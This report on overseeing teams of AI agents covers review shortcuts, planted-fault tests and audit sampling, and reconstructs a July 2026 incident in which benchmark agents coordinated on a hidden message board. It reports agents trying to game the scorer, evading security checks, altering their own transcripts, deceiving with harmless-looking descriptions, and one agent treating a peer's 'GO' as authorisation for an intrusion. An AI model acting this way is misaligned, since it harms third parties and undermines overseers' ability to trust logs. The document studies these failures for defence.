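The developers put much of their effort into the time before the agent started. They wrote instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, agreed a plan with it and split the job into small pieces. They rarely watched it work, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning. Some noticed trouble only through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Afterwards they reviewed the result, often with one of these shortcuts:

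| What developers relied on | What they inferred | How it could fail in the purchasing example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's plan | The agent did what it had planned | The plan includes a register query that Checker never makes |
| Passing tests | The work is correct | The test confirms that an approval exists, but not what Checker based it on |
| A quick look at the output and summary | Any serious problem would stand out | The missing query leaves nothing to notice |
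| The agent's apparent expertise | It is probably right about unfamiliar matters | The overseer does not know the licensing rules and defers to Checker |

One developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is weak evidence if the agents tend to make the same mistakes, as language models often do.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary because nobody can read everything. That is reasonable, but some shortcuts are much safer than others. Relying on a good test is safer than relying on a plan, because the test checks the result itself and the plan only describes the intended work. Developers also checked more closely when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while others let agents run freely on prototypes.

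When the interviews took place, in July and August 2025, the developers mostly gave agents small tasks. The researchers suggest this is one reason the developers saw little need to watch the agents work. Agents now often do jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, so reviewing only the end result leaves much more work unexamined.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes an error that such a review can miss. Researchers in a biology laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range and passed. The researchers found the error only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.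 Passi also worked on the interview study, so the two sources are not fully independent.

Checker could pass in the same way if it skipped the register and the licence happened to be valid. An overseer who reviews only bad orders will not see the fault until the next expired licence comes up.

### Making a long trace readable

Overseers cannot realistically read everything. Passi and Singh describe a run in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to work out which two US presidential birthplaces are farthest apart. Reading that log once at 240 words a minute would take about half an hour. An overseer who only read logs, without checking any claims, could finish 16 of that length in an eight-hour day.

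Many agent products now display the current plan, recent actions and the material the agent is working from. Passi and Singh object that designers often show what is easy to extract instead of what a person needs to notice. They recommend showing a few cues that reveal a fault while there is still time to act. For example, one laboratory researcher used a plot of the movement of a fly's left and right front legs. The two lines should rise and fall alternately when the fly walks. If they don't, something went wrong earlier in the analysis.

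Such a cue reveals only some faults. The laboratory uses two programming languages, one of which numbers video frames from zero and the other from one. An agent that overlooks this attaches every label to the wrong frame, and the plot still looks plausible. The company should therefore record which faults each cue can reveal and find another check for the rest.

For the purchasing team, a useful cue would be the time of the register's reply, placed beside the time of Checker's approval. A blank space would show a missing reply, which is hard to notice in a long conversation.

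Tools can help an overseer with a large collection of traces in several ways:

- **Search.** Software can list every approval that has no earlier register query. This works well for faults that someone has already defined, provided the logs are complete.
- **Summaries and diagrams.** One developer in Dhanorkar's study had an agent draw how data moved through a large change to a program, then used the drawing to check that the main parts were connected correctly. The agent could leave out a connection, so each line in such a diagram should link to the record behind it.
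- **Replay.** Rerunning the agents from a changed handoff takes longest, so it suits the few cases that search or a summary has picked out.

Controls need the same scrutiny as displays. Passi and Singh point out that a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it. Some of the developers Dhanorkar studied also found that correcting an agent partway through did not get it back on track, and one preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. A company should test whether its overseers can stop and restart an agent in this way before an order goes out.

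### Testing reviewers with planted faults

The company can measure how well its reviewers work by giving them cases to which it already knows the answers:

1. Take copies of real jobs and plant one fault in some of them, such as a deleted register query or an expiry date that disappears between two agents.
2. Leave other jobs clean. Include some that look odd but are correct, so that reviewers can't succeed by flagging everything unusual.
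3. Include faults that did not affect the result, like the one in the fruit-fly analysis.
4. Mix the cases in random order and don't tell reviewers how many are faulty. Give them the time and tools they have in their normal work.
5. Count a fault as caught only if the reviewer identifies it. A vague feeling that something is wrong should not count.

Suppose the company tries two displays on similar reviewers, with 40 faulty and 160 clean jobs for each. These results are invented:

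| | Full traces | Summary with links to the traces |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught | 22 of 40 (55%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| False alarms | 8 of 160 (5%) | 24 of 160 (15%) |
| Average time per job | 12 minutes | 4 minutes |

The summary seems much better at revealing faults, but reviewers who used it also raised three times as many false alarms. They may simply have become quicker to object. Psychologists separate the two effects with a measure called sensitivity, where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve:

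$$d'=z(\text{share of faults caught})-z(\text{share of clean jobs flagged})$$

*d′* is 1.77 for the full traces and 1.71 for the summary, so the reviewers were about equally good at telling faulty jobs from clean ones with either. The summary mainly made them more willing to flag a job as faulty. It still saved them two thirds of the time, which may be reason enough to use it.

The company also has to consider how rare faults are in real work. If ten of 1,000 orders are faulty, reviewers using the summary would catch seven or eight and raise about 149 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 20 would be real. With the full traces, they would catch five or six and raise about 50 false alarms, so roughly one in ten would be real. The better choice depends on how much harm a missed fault would do and who has time to investigate the alarms.

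The test may also overstate how well reviewers catch errors, because a fifth of its cases are faulty, which gives reviewers good reason to stay alert. Passi and Singh warn that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people become complacent. After the first test, the company could occasionally plant faults in ordinary work over several months, with a safeguard that stops the planted jobs from causing real orders. The company should also include natural failures from its own past, since attribution tools have found planted errors much more easily.

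### How many interactions to check

A reviewer who cannot check everything can check a random sample. If a share *p* of interactions is faulty and the reviewer recognises a share *r* of the faults they see, the chance of finding at least one in *n* checks is

$$P=1-(1-pr)^n$$

If 1% of interactions are faulty, a reviewer who recognises every fault has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one in 100 checks. A reviewer who recognises only half the faults has a 39% chance (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). To have a 95% chance, the first reviewer needs about 300 checks and the second about 600.

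If a perfect reviewer finds no faults in 100 randomly chosen interactions, the company can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of all interactions are faulty. If the reviewer misses half the faults, that limit rises to about 6%. An audit report of 100 checks with no faults found therefore needs to include the reviewer's score from the planted-fault test.

For a team of agents, the company also has to decide what counts as one item to sample. The auditor should sample orders and read all the traces for each one. If the auditor instead independently samples 10% of Finder's traces and 10% of Checker's, both traces for a given order will be in the sample only 1% of the time. If Buyer's traces are sampled the same way, all three will be there only 0.1% of the time, so the auditor will almost never see a complete chain of handoffs.

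The formula assumes that faults occur at random. If they all involve one supplier or began with last week's change to Checker's instructions, the company will find them sooner by sampling more of those decisions. A random sample of separate decisions would also miss tacit coordination, which shows up only in long runs of both agents' records.

### Does the threat of a check keep agents honest?

Checks can also deter an agent from misreporting, which might reduce how many checks the company needs. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) tested this with two GPT-4.1 agents, a trader that proposed deals and a risk manager that accepted or rejected them. The trader could attach up to four claims that software could check, such as that the deal was within the risk limit.

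In the first comparison, the risk manager approved more than 96% of borderline deals that complied with the rules when the trader attached claims, and at most about 9% when it did not. The gap is partly by design, because the risk manager had a rule to reject unclear deals without checkable claims. The gap also shows how much useful business such a rule can block if agents do not supply evidence.

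Bańka and Chudziak then audited 30% of proposals and varied how many claims each audit checked, with 1,000 simulated proposals per setting:

| Claims checked per audit | Audits that found a problem | Approved deals that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 22% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 26% | 1.0% |

The results do not establish the paper's conclusion that checking one random claim deters misreporting about as well as checking all four. In the earlier experiment, under 1% of approved deals broke the rules even without audits, so there was little misconduct to deter.

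Their own model also suggests that deterrence was not the cause. An agent gains *V* if a bad deal gets through and loses *L* if an audit catches it. If honest and misleading reports cost the same to write, cheating stops paying when the chance of detection reaches

$$p_{\text{detect}}\ge\frac{V}{V+L}$$

In the standard setting, *V* was 1 and *L* was 2, so the chance of detection had to be at least one third. Audits covered only 30% of proposals, so the chance could not be that high. When the researchers raised *V* to 2 and cut *L* to 1, the required chance rose to two thirds, yet only 0.4% of approved deals broke the rules. The trader apparently had some other reason to report honestly, such as its training or its instructions.

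This experiment does not show that one check is enough for a purchasing company. If one of a proposal's four claims is false, auditing 30% of proposals and checking one random claim in each catches it 7.5% of the time. That figure assumes, as the experiment did, that the check is always right. If a human reviewer recognises half the faults, it falls below 4%. If the most important claim is "licence verified", software can compare every such claim with the register, and the company can keep its random checks for claims that need judgement.

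### Using AI to decide what people read

An AI summariser can read every trace and pass the suspicious ones to a person. Suppose it reads 10,000 interactions, of which 100 are faulty, and flags 80% of the faulty ones and 5% of the clean ones. A person has 575 to review, including 80 that are faulty. At 4 minutes each, that takes about 38 hours, compared with 667 for the full set. If the reviewer recognises half the faults, they find 40, compared with about three in a random sample of 575.

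The summariser lets the reviewer cover far more interactions, but 20 faults never reach a person. They are hard to find by sampling because they lie among 9,425 unflagged interactions. A reviewer who recognises half the faults would need about 2,800 random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Planting faults is a much easier way to measure what the summariser misses. If the company plants 100 and the summariser flags 80, its true detection rate for faults of that kind is probably between about 71% and 87%. The company should also look at which faults the summariser missed. If all 20 were confident notes that nobody had verified, that would be more worrying than 20 unrelated misses, because the summariser would have the same weakness as Checker. A shared weakness is more likely if both run on the same model, so the company should try a summariser built on a different one.

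An AI summary can also contain errors, as the work of AI analysts did in the investigation of the July 2026 incident. The company can test whether reviewers catch such errors by planting a false statement in the summary and leaving the trace intact. For example, it could insert a claim that Checker verified the licence when the trace contains no register query. If most reviewers approve the order without opening the trace, the links to the evidence are not an effective safeguard. The company could then require reviewers to open the register's reply before approving an order, and run the test again.

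## Reconstructing the joint reasoning of 1,200 agents after the July 2026 incident

In the summer of 2026, three researchers had to explain what roughly 1,200 agents had done together over five days. They had far more text than they could read, and nobody had designed the records for this purpose.

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some of their tasks were impossible. While looking for ways to cheat, agents discovered that they could leave messages for each other, and about 1,200 of them used the resulting message board. About 700 then took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

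Most of these agents hoped to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it. They already had a way to work out the answers, but believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. They were wrong, and could have got full marks days earlier by submitting those answers.

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed it on 21 July. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe how they reconstructed the events. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, which both study risks from AI.

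### Six days at OpenAI

The researchers and OpenAI first agreed on seven questions. These covered which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the benchmark contributed. OpenAI planned a single two-day visit but invited the researchers back twice:

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the researchers could do |
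|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Write a partial draft, which warned that they could not draw confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Decode shared files, estimate when actions happened and begin tracing messages |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Trace almost any message to its writer and work out the history of the agents' projects |

They also had about 1.2 million entries from the message board, although the full set arrived late on the last day of the first visit. Most entries were fragments of about 6,000 files, and only about 63,000 were ordinary messages. Agents wrote these messages in a shorthand that was hard to follow without knowing what the writer had been doing. The transcripts included the agents' reasoning text, and many were millions of tokens long.

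OpenAI selected the earlier transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit, it searched for any agent that had interacted with the message board. The second method is better for studying joint reasoning, because an agent can influence what others do without taking much part in the final act.

The researchers took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which they estimate was worth about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They had to request data instead of retrieving it themselves. OpenAI had also restricted access to the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents involved, so the researchers could not run it to replay a decision with a message changed.

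### Putting the actions in order

The transcripts contained approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. To estimate these, the researchers looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date. They then spaced the steps between two such moments evenly:

$$t_k=t_0+\frac{k}{n}\,(t_1-t_0)$$

Here *t*<sub>0</sub> and *t*<sub>1</sub> are the known times, *n* is the number of steps from one to the other, and *t<sub>k</sub>* is the estimate for step *k*. If an agent saw that the time was 10:00, and ten steps later saw that it was 10:20, the estimate for step 4 is 10:08.

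The researchers tested this by hiding known times one by one and estimating each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test is weak evidence about accuracy over long stretches without one. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates between known times were within a few minutes.

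That is good enough to show that agents were sharing ways to cheat two days before the intrusion, but not which of two agents acted first when they were seconds apart, unless the record also links their actions.

### Finding out who wrote and read each message

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, went through the transcripts in sections. In each section, it picked up to five important messages the agent had written and ten the agent had read, and summarised them using the surrounding context. The researchers then matched the messages' writers with their readers.

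The model also rated how much each message changed what its reader did, in an attempt to measure positive listening. At the height of the intrusion, a majority of all messages concerned Hugging Face, but the share was about 90% among those rated highly important. However, the ratings come from a model's reading of the transcripts, not from replays.

### Twelve searches through the transcripts

The researchers also had GPT-5.6 Sol search every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour. It explained the context of each example and rated it from 1 to 5. A second AI analyst then read the highest-rated examples and a random sample of the others.

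| Behaviour | What the search found |
|---|---|
| Taking part in the intrusion | About 700 agents |
| Communicating outside the main board | Several other channels |
| Deleting or changing messages | Attempts, but no successes |
| Attacking others on the way to Hugging Face | No other major target except OpenAI, on a quick reading |
| Large joint projects | The researchers had little time to read the results |
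| Team structures and coordination | The researchers had little time to read the results |
| Helping other agents for no clear benefit | Many examples |
| Deceiving people | A few examples, such as harmless-looking descriptions of malicious changes |
| Evading automated security checks | Frequent examples, mostly from an earlier search of about 285 transcripts |
| Tampering with transcripts | At least 96 transcripts with altered entries |
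| Manipulating their own reasoning text to fool the scorer | No evidence |
| Alerting people | Three to six agents considered it and none did it |

The researchers had little time to read the results of the two searches most directly about how the agents worked together, so their account of that subject relies more on traced messages and selected episodes.

An earlier search for deception had found none of the altered entries, and even the dedicated search missed an alteration by the agent that had founded the message board.

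### How complete was the record?

To find out how much was missing, the researchers randomly chose 100 messages that agents had posted between 7 and 13 July, leaving out file fragments. An AI analyst then searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more it found the agent but not the action, in some cases because the transcript ended too early or a restart had wiped part of it. One message remained unexplained. (The published breakdown adds up to 101, so the researchers may have counted one message twice.)

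With 93 successes in 100, the 95% confidence interval for the share of messages traceable to an exact action runs from about 86% to 97%. For the share traceable to an agent, the lower limit comes from asking how large the missing share *q* could be if a sample of 100 still had a 2.5% chance of containing at most one missing case:

$$(1-q)^{100}+100\,q\,(1-q)^{99}=0.025$$

The solution is about 5.5%, so agents in the dataset wrote at least about 94.5% of the messages. Wijk and colleagues put the figure at "well over 95%", which is a reasonable estimate from 99 in 100, though the sample alone does not quite establish it. Many of the transcripts have small gaps, so Wijk and colleagues estimate that they contain a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

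The test covers only messages on the main board, so it can't detect a conversation held elsewhere or an agent that read the board but never wrote on it. It could also miss an agent that wrote little but mattered a lot. If an agent wrote one of every thousand messages, a random sample of 100 would contain none of its messages about 90% of the time.

Still, the test was very useful, because an earlier version had exposed a serious gap in the dataset. During the second visit, 15 of 100 sampled messages concerned the Hugging Face intrusion, and the researchers could find the writers of only three in their 285 or so transcripts. OpenAI searched more carefully and found six. Both results were imprecise, with confidence intervals of roughly 4% to 48% and 16% to 68%. OpenAI then sampled 2,000 messages, identified about 300 that were clearly about the intrusion, and traced 25% of those to transcripts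 in the dataset. It concluded that the dataset held roughly 30% of the activity and invited the researchers back to examine a fuller one.

### What the fuller record changed

"PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in messages, was part of an agent's name and usually referred to one of the most important coordinators on the board. With the smaller set, the researchers had thought it was a stage of some large project. They had also been unsure whether each name on the board belonged to a single agent. Once they could trace nearly every message, they found that it usually did.

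After the second visit, they still could not say how sophisticated the coordination was. With the fuller set, they could follow projects from one agent to the next, and they discovered that agents had altered entries in their own transcripts.

Some conclusions needed much less data. The researchers searched 10 to 30 transcripts and found strong evidence that agents knew their behaviour was unintended, because the agents often said so in their reasoning text. An overseer can learn a lot about what individual agents thought from a modest sample, but the researchers needed nearly the whole record to work out how the agents worked together.

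### Orders that passed through several agents

An agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 started the main board to ask for help with an impossible task. About ten hours later, a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself, and PHASEONE10841 gave it a file of notes. The new agent sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active.

Agents that accepted the successor's assignments often passed parts of the work to other agents. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received an assignment that led back to the successor. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%. The transcript of an agent at the end of such a chain would show a request from a peer, but not where the request began.

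But most agents seem to have joined the intrusion without being told to. AI analysts examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and labelled their apparent reasons, sometimes giving an agent more than one. They judged that 97 hoped to learn about the scorer or gain access to it, while only 25 were following a direct assignment or a division of labour. The researchers had no time to check these labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined because they had the same problem and had just learned of a promising way to solve it.

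### Habits that spread

The board soon had so many entries that agents struggled to find replies. On 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox, but no other agent used it. About five hours later, a different agent apparently came up with the same idea independently, and other agents used its mailbox. The researchers later found an agent that looked at another agent's mailbox and then made its own, noting that it was following a new convention. Without a record of what agents read, an investigator could not distinguish copying from independent invention.

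Agents also developed rules for asking others to wait or to veto a plan. In one case, an agent responsible for a shared file had gone quiet, and a teammate announced a countdown before replacing the file. The first agent returned later and thanked it. In another case, an agent proposed something riskier, allowed only about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when it received none. A log that recorded only "no veto" would make these two decisions look equally well supported.

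On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents began adding digital signatures to important messages. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### Risking their own task for the group

Some experiments could help the group but were likely to ruin the task of the agent that tried them. One agent urged another to try an experiment that might crash it permanently. The second agent agreed, announced the attempt and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, other agents were posting warnings on the board not to repeat it. The second agent's transcript stops soon after the experiment, and only the board shows that others were waiting for the result.

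The successor to PHASEONE10841 also appointed recruiters, who looked for agents nearly out of budget and persuaded them to run such experiments. A recruiter told one hesitant agent that its task was already lost and that the result would help hundreds of others. The agent's reasoning text suggests that it decided to go ahead, but the researchers could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

Wijk and colleagues describe the agents as strongly willing to help peers, and agents often wrote that they were acting for the collective. But several volunteers wrote that their own chances were close to zero, so they were giving up little. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment cancelled its own attempt minutes before submitting its work, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

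### Altered entries and missing channels

The researchers found altered entries in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The alterations they found were all small tests and easy to spot. In one, a command's recorded output did not match what the command should have produced. At least 20% of agents had expressed interest in tampering with their transcripts, always with the stated aim of fooling the automated scorer, not people. More skilful alterations might have gone undetected, but the researchers would then have expected to find some attempts of intermediate skill too.

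The false output was already in place when the system recorded it, so a tamper-proof log would have preserved it. Hugging Face's own records were separate evidence that helped OpenAI connect its agents to the intrusion, because both companies had found the same stolen credentials.

Agents also communicated outside the main board. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of their messages on the service where they set it up, but the researchers did not check that figure carefully, and agents also used outside services. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents gained enough control to delete messages. The researchers think deletions are unlikely to have changed the record much, but cannot rule it out.

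### Analysts from the same family as the suspects

The three researchers could not have read this material in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. It produced well over a thousand pages, which were hard to check. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

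GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one episode, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with a harmless-looking description. GPT-5.6 Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. These errors are worse than random ones because they all make the agents look better.

About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that did the analysis. The researchers saw no sign that it had lied, but they doubt they would have noticed. A second analysis by another developer's model would have helped, but OpenAI would have had to let that model read its confidential records.

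### What OpenAI kept out of the report

OpenAI could remove any non-public information. The researchers' private report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts of reasoning text, but OpenAI limited them to 30, so they paraphrased others. Except where they noted otherwise, they judged that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

The investigation also covered only 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from 7 July onwards. The researchers did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or how well the company had responded. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some decisions about the text. They stand by their conclusions, but they had a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

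### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI published a technical report the same day, 26 August, that covers much of what the outside researchers could not examine. Agents had begun leaving each other messages during training in May, and an internal team noticed some of this late that month. On 27 June, responders linked unusual network activity to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The leaders who handled an outage in early July did not realise how significant the messages were. People at OpenAI had separate pieces of the evidence too, and nobody put them together in time.

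OpenAI could also compare agents that used the board with agents that did not. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a task that a model had solved. The METR and Redwood researchers could not have compared the two groups of agents from their transcripts, because every agent in their main set had interacted with the board.

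The two reports seem to conflict about tampering. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both could be right if the monitors use a different log, but neither report states whether they do. The reports also differ on simpler facts. OpenAI writes that an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while Wijk and colleagues mention two.

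A critical review, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, objects that the company's report contains almost none of the models' own reasoning. OpenAI's shorter companion piece, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), quotes some and states that the company was not running its monitoring of reasoning text on these tests. It adds that the current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion. This claim is encouraging but weak evidence about future incidents, because OpenAI had used this incident to improve its detection of the same kinds of behaviour.

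### Later disclosures and outside access

OpenAI at first treated the incident mainly as a security breach. By September, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company attributed it to models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. It still considered the incident the most severe activity of its kind that it had found. On 16 September, the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which set out a voluntary process for disclosing such behaviour, with six reports on cases from the previous six months.

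In November, OpenAI announced a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for agreeing the scope, resolving disputes, talking to employees, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. In August, the outside researchers had to settle these matters during the investigation, and did not receive a nearly complete set of transcripts until their last two days on site. Agreeing in advance which records investigators will receive could save the most time, because an incomplete set can mislead them about how the agents worked together.

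### Do the lessons apply to teams that are allowed to cooperate?

These frequencies, including the 7% of transcripts that contained altered entries, probably do not apply to other companies' transcripts. The agents had impossible tasks, very large budgets and reduced safeguards, and most ran on a model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. In a later test, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

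The way agents treated each other's instructions is more likely to carry over. OpenAI describes an agent that wanted to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and recognised that its user had not asked for this. It paused, but when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it continued, reasoning that it was now authorised. The second agent had no authority to approve the action. Buyer could make the same mistake with an approval from Checker, or from any agent that sounded like Checker. A signature would confirm who sent the approval but not whether the sender had the right to give it.

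OpenAI also believes the unauthorised messaging grew out of training in which models learned to collaborate through an official tool. If so, agents that have an approved channel may still leave notes for each other elsewhere, so overseers of authorised teams have reason to look for such notes.

Other behaviour from the incident would be normal in an authorised team. A coordinator is supposed to hand out work, and an agent may rightly abandon its own part of a job to help the rest. Software that flagged every long chain of assignments would raise many false alarms, so the overseer has to check whether the goal at the top of the chain came from someone entitled to set it.

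An authorised team is also much easier to investigate because the company can record from the start when each action happened and who wrote and read each message. The company should still test whether the record is complete by starting from evidence outside it. For the purchasing agents, an auditor could draw 100 orders at random from the payment records and try to trace each one back through Buyer, Checker and Finder. If the auditor can't trace 20 of them, the company should find out why before relying on the logs to explain an unlawful order.
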